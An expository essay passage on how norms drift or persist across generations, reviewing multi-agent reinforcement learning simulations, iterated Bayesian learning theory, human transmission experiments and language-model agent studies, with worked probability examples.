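Something like this may have happened among Vinitsky and colleagues' simulated agents. Each agent trains a classifier to predict what the group will punish and earns a bonus for punishing accordingly. In the main experiments, the classifiers stopped learning after 50 million steps. In ten further runs of the pollution environment, they kept learning past that point. The group's total reward rose sharply early in training and then quickly fell.

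They suggest two possible explanations. One is catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses what it learned earlier as it trains on new data. Once agents stop a punished behaviour, the classifier receives no more examples of it and loses what it learned about the group punishing it, so the behaviour can return.

The other explanation is that the classifiers learned from mistaken punishments. Agents gave up free riding quickly, but they may have kept firing at random as they explored. Most of their targets would then have been agents doing useful work, so the classifiers would have learned to recommend punishing them.

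The classifiers' training could have made this worse, because it gave punished and unpunished opportunities equal total weight. In an invented example, agents fire at free riders in 10 per cent of opportunities and at workers in 1 per cent. If half of the opportunities involve free riders, an ideal classifier gives workers a probability of punishment of 0.15. If only 1 per cent involve free riders, that figure rises to 0.48, even though the rate of firing at workers hasn't changed. The threshold for the bonus is 0.5, so a small classifier error could then give agents a bonus for hitting workers.

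Vinitsky and colleagues could not establish which explanation was right, and both may be. Data on whom the agents punished as the reward fell would help to decide between them. If the classifiers had forgotten, free riders would have escaped punishment. If they had learned from mistaken punishments, workers would have been punished more often.

Stopping the classifiers' training prevented the collapse, but agents could still change their behavior. In the berry environment, the classifiers still predicted punishments fairly well after their training stopped, so the norm probably did not drift far. Groups that had settled on blue berries did drift slightly, perhaps because no agent prefers blue.

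### Passing norms to the next generation

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan tested whether norms survive when the agents who hold them die. Their learners inferred norms from what others did, without any sanctions. Six agents lived together, two in each of three roles, and three of them knew the norms from the start. When an agent died, a replacement took over its role and began by giving each candidate rule a probability of 5 per cent.

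Prohibitions, such as a ban on picking apples where few are left, survived even when agents lived for only 50 steps, but the group lost all its obligations, such as the cleaners' duty to clean the river, even when agents lived for 600 steps. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan had not expected the obligations to disappear, because a single learner had picked up most of them within 300 steps when it lived among agents who were certain of them.

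One reason is the number of agents a newcomer can learn from. The ban on picking apples applies to everyone, so a newcomer can watch five others comply. Only cleaners have to clean, so a new cleaner has just one other cleaner to learn from.

Another likely reason is how the agents dealt with uncertainty. Every ten steps, each agent drew a new set of norms to follow, including each norm with a probability equal to its belief in it. If the new set left out an obligation the agent was carrying out, the agent gave up and went back to collecting apples. Suppose a cleaner believes in its duty with a probability of 0.8 and needs 20 steps to complete it. It has to draw the duty at least twice in a row, which happens at most 64 per cent of the time. If its belief falls to 0.4, that drops to at most 16 per cent. Other agents then see less cleaning and believe in the duty less, so they clean less themselves.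 Leaving out a prohibition for ten steps does less damage, because the agent may not come near a forbidden apple in that time.

Sanctions might have helped, since rebuking a cleaner who walks away would show that the duty still exists. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan suggest adding sanctions, both as evidence of norms and as a motive to comply, but did not test this.

Newcomers can also add to a norm. The language models that Wynn and colleagues tested often copied individual members' habits, such as adding a star, along with the symbol that the norm required. If a second newcomer learned from the first, it would see more stars and have more reason to think they were required. Wynn and colleagues did not test this.

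### Norms that begin by accident

In another experiment, Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan started with three learning agents and no norms. At first, each agent gave each of 68 candidate rules a 5 per cent chance of existing, so it tried out three or four at a time. When one agent followed a rule, the others saw this and became slightly more confident that the rule existed, which made them more likely to follow it too. Within 300 steps, the agents agreed on several rules.

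Many of these rules served no purpose. Judging by the published frequencies, a rule against moving when more than 55 per cent of the river is polluted appeared in eight of 13 runs, and a rule against moving while facing east appeared in six. A useful rule, which required agents in one of the roles to clean the river when it was more than 30 per cent polluted, was as common as the most common useless one.

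Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan think useless rules persisted because the agents were motivated to obey any norm they believed in. An agent lost as much reward by breaking any prohibition as it gained by eating an apple, whatever the rule was for. The whole group came to believe in the rule about the 55 per cent level, which their single learner had inferred by mistake. Since nobody enforced these rules, they were shared expectations rather than norms in the full sense.

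### Where a chain of learners ends up

Under some conditions, we can predict where inferred norms will end up, even though their drift may look random. The theory comes from research on how languages change. In iterated learning, each person learns from the behaviour of someone who learned in the same way. Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, proved that a chain of Bayesian learners can converge on their prior beliefs, whatever the first learner knew.

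Suppose each newcomer to an office infers whether there is a rule against taking phone calls by watching one colleague once while somebody takes a call. Colleagues who believe in the rule object 60 per cent of the time, and those who don't object 5 per cent of the time. Each newcomer initially gives the rule a 20 per cent probability. By Bayes's rule, an objection raises this to 75 per cent, and silence lowers it to about 10 per cent. The newcomer then adopts the rule with that probability and becomes the example for the next newcomer.

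A newcomer who watches a believer ends up without the rule 51 per cent of the time. One who watches a non-believer adopts it 13 per cent of the time. In the long run, the probability that a member of the chain believes in the rule is

gain / (gain + loss) = 0.13 / (0.13 + 0.51) ≈ 0.20,

which is the prior. If the first colleague certainly believes in the rule, the next four people do so with probabilities of 49, 30, 24 and 21 per cent.

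More evidence slows the change but does not alter where it ends. If each newcomer watches ten occasions instead of one, the probability is still 86 per cent after four newcomers, but it falls to about 28 per cent after 50. The drift continues because the prior affects every newcomer's conclusion, while the first colleague's knowledge enters the chain only once.

The result holds only if all learners have the same prior, know how beliefs lead to behaviour, and learn from one predecessor each. The chain must also be able to move from any belief to any other, so people must be able to abandon any rule they adopt. Finally, learners must adopt each hypothesis with a probability equal to their belief in it. If they always choose the most probable one, the chain exaggerates differences in the prior. In the office, only 11 per cent would then believe in the rule in the long run. With a prior of 5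 per cent, one objection would convince nobody, and the rule would disappear with the first newcomer.

Griffiths and Kalish describe a prior as the amount of evidence someone needs before adopting a hypothesis. This can depend on memory or on experience in other areas, so a prior need not be innate. Different kinds of learners should therefore change a norm in different ways. Anagnou and Salge describe a study by Vallinder and Hughes in which cooperation among language model agents rose, declined or collapsed over ten generations, depending on the model. This fits the theory, although the models may also have responded differently to the payoffs.

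Experiments with people provide some support. *Iterated Learning* (Kalish, 2007) reports that chains of participants who learned mathematical functions from one another moved towards their own biases, as predicted. *Persistence of Contrasting Traditions in Cultural Evolution* (Caldwell and Eve, 2014) describes an early experiment by Jacobs and Campbell in which accomplices introduced a counterintuitive belief. Social influence alone could not sustain the belief, as participants kept shifting towards more natural answers.

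Caldwell and Eve's own experiment shows that the speed of change depends on how well people can judge the alternatives. Chains of five people built towers from spaghetti and modelling clay, and the first person in each chain saw photographs of one of two designs. Some participants knew their pay depended directly on the tower's height. Others believed the tower would first have to survive structural tests, which never took place. Later builders who expected tests kept an average of 2.5 of the four features of one original design and 1.9 of the other. For those who expected none, the averages were 1.1 and 1.4. By analogy, people may keep a norm longer when they cannot tell what would happen if they broke it. However, the experiment studied tower designs rather than norms, and nobody punished an unusual design.

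### From "unsafe" to "forbidden"

Drift can also turn advice into a norm. Partington, Kamtekar and Nichols (2025), in *Norms emerge through iterated learning*, returned to the invented island of Hibbles and Glerks. They told participants that purple berries were poisonous to Glerks and so unsafe for them to eat. Participants imagined being a Glerk parent and wrote what they would tell their child. Each participant in the next generation read one of these messages, chosen at random, and wrote a new one. Four other scenarios involved dangers such as climbing trees with weak branches. The experiment had four generations, and the analysis included 1,859 people.

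Participants also rated statements about the act from 1 (strongly disagree) to 6 (strongly agree). The mean rating for "forbidden" was 3.48 among people who had only read the original text and 4.32 in the fourth generation. For "punished", it rose from 3.21 to 3.82. Participants still agreed that the act was unsafe, but slightly less strongly.

Partington and colleagues identify two causes. First, teachers prefer short messages, and "Don't eat the purple berries" is shorter than the same command with a reason. Someone who hears only the command cannot pass on the reason, so even a weak preference for brevity has a growing effect as the command is passed on. Second, learners tend to read a bare command as a rule, although it could equally be advice. When the colleague told the engineer "Not in here", a bystander could have taken it for a rule even if the colleague only meant that the room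 had a bad signal.

Four more studies varied the starting text or the audience. The table shows how much the mean rating for "forbidden" changed with each generation.

| Study | Starting point | Change per generation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The act is unsafe for Glerks | +0.24 |
| 2 | Glerks dislike the berries because they find them "icky" | +0.64 |
| 3 | The berries are unsafe for Hibbles, but a Glerk parent is teaching a Glerk child | +0.63 |
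| 4 | Glerks are not allowed to eat the berries | −0.21 |
| 5 | The act is unsafe, and a Glerk is teaching a new arrival instead of a child | +0.26 |

Studies 2 and 3 show that a norm can emerge even when there is no danger to the people it binds. In study 2, participants came to believe in a danger that the original text had not mentioned, and the mean rating for "unsafe" rose from 2.68 to 4.62. In study 3, a fact about Hibbles became a rule for Glerks. Few people in the first generation gave Glerks a bare command not to eat the berries, but 44 per cent of the fourth generation did.

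Study 4 tested whether an existing rule would last. It did, although the mean rating for "forbidden" declined slightly, to 4.93 in the fourth generation. This is above the 4.32 in study 1, but the chains that started with a rule and those that started with a danger were moving towards each other. Iterated learning would predict this movement, but four generations are too few to show where the chains would end up.

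Participants in all five studies read descriptions and saw no punishments. The results show that people came to expect punishment, but not that they would have punished anyone or inferred the same rule from watching punishments. Each learner also heard from only one person, and disagreement between teachers might stop advice from becoming a rule. All the participants were English-speaking adults in the United States.

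### What slows drift

Giving a reason with a sanction might stop observers from inferring more than the punisher meant. The closest evidence comes from the study of "icky" berries. People given a command without a reason rated the act 1.25 points higher on "forbidden" than people given a command with one. Each person read a randomly assigned message, but the messages with reasons may have differed in other ways too.

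Reasons may not help preserve a norm that already exists. In study 4, the rule survived without one, and participants increasingly supplied their own, telling others that the berries were dangerous. Partington and colleagues think this contributed to the small decline in ratings for "forbidden", because people were less likely to infer a prohibition from a command that came with an explanation. Reasons are also easily lost, as the shrinking messages in study 1 show. Reasons may mainly help a group decide whether to keep a norm. People who know that a food taboo began in a time of scarcity can drop it when food is plentiful.

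A record of past punishments can preserve evidence of a norm that would otherwise disappear as people comply. In the example of 100 acts a day, a year in which violations are rare produces about 180 correct punishments, which a newcomer could read about in an afternoon. The same year also produces about 360 mistaken punishments, so the record has to include unpunished acts too, just as it has to when enforcement is biased.

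The evidence that records prevent drift is only indirect. Vinitsky and colleagues' groups did better with a shared record of sanctions than with private ones, and stopping the classifiers' training preserved what they had learned earlier, when violations were common. However, a classifier that has stopped learning cannot detect a real change in the group's norms, and an old record could likewise keep an abandoned norm in force. Groups can also record the norm itself. In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025), language model agents vote on a norm, and every agent receives the adopted text before its next decisions. The agents therefore do not need to infer the norm from behaviour, but the study did not test whether this prevents drift.

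Overlap between generations gives newcomers more people to learn from and more time to learn. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan found that the norms that survived were those every agent could demonstrate, which suggests that both matter. They varied agents' lifespans but not the number of teachers each newcomer had, so they did not measure the effect of overlap separately.

Smith (2009), in *Iterated learning in populations of Bayesian agents*, showed mathematically that learning from several teachers can stop a population from converging on its prior. In one example, learners choose between two languages, which they initially consider 60 and 40 per cent likely. Each learner hears three utterances, possibly from different people, and 5 per cent of utterances are errors. The less favoured language takes over if more than about 55 per cent of people speak it at the start. A learner who hears it twice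 and the other language once treats this as 19 to 1 evidence in its favour, which easily outweighs the prior.

Smith's learners must choose a single language and assume that their teachers all speak the same one, so more sophisticated learners might behave differently. If norms work the same way, a norm that most members hold could survive even if newcomers find it implausible. The same process would protect a spurious norm once most members believed in it.
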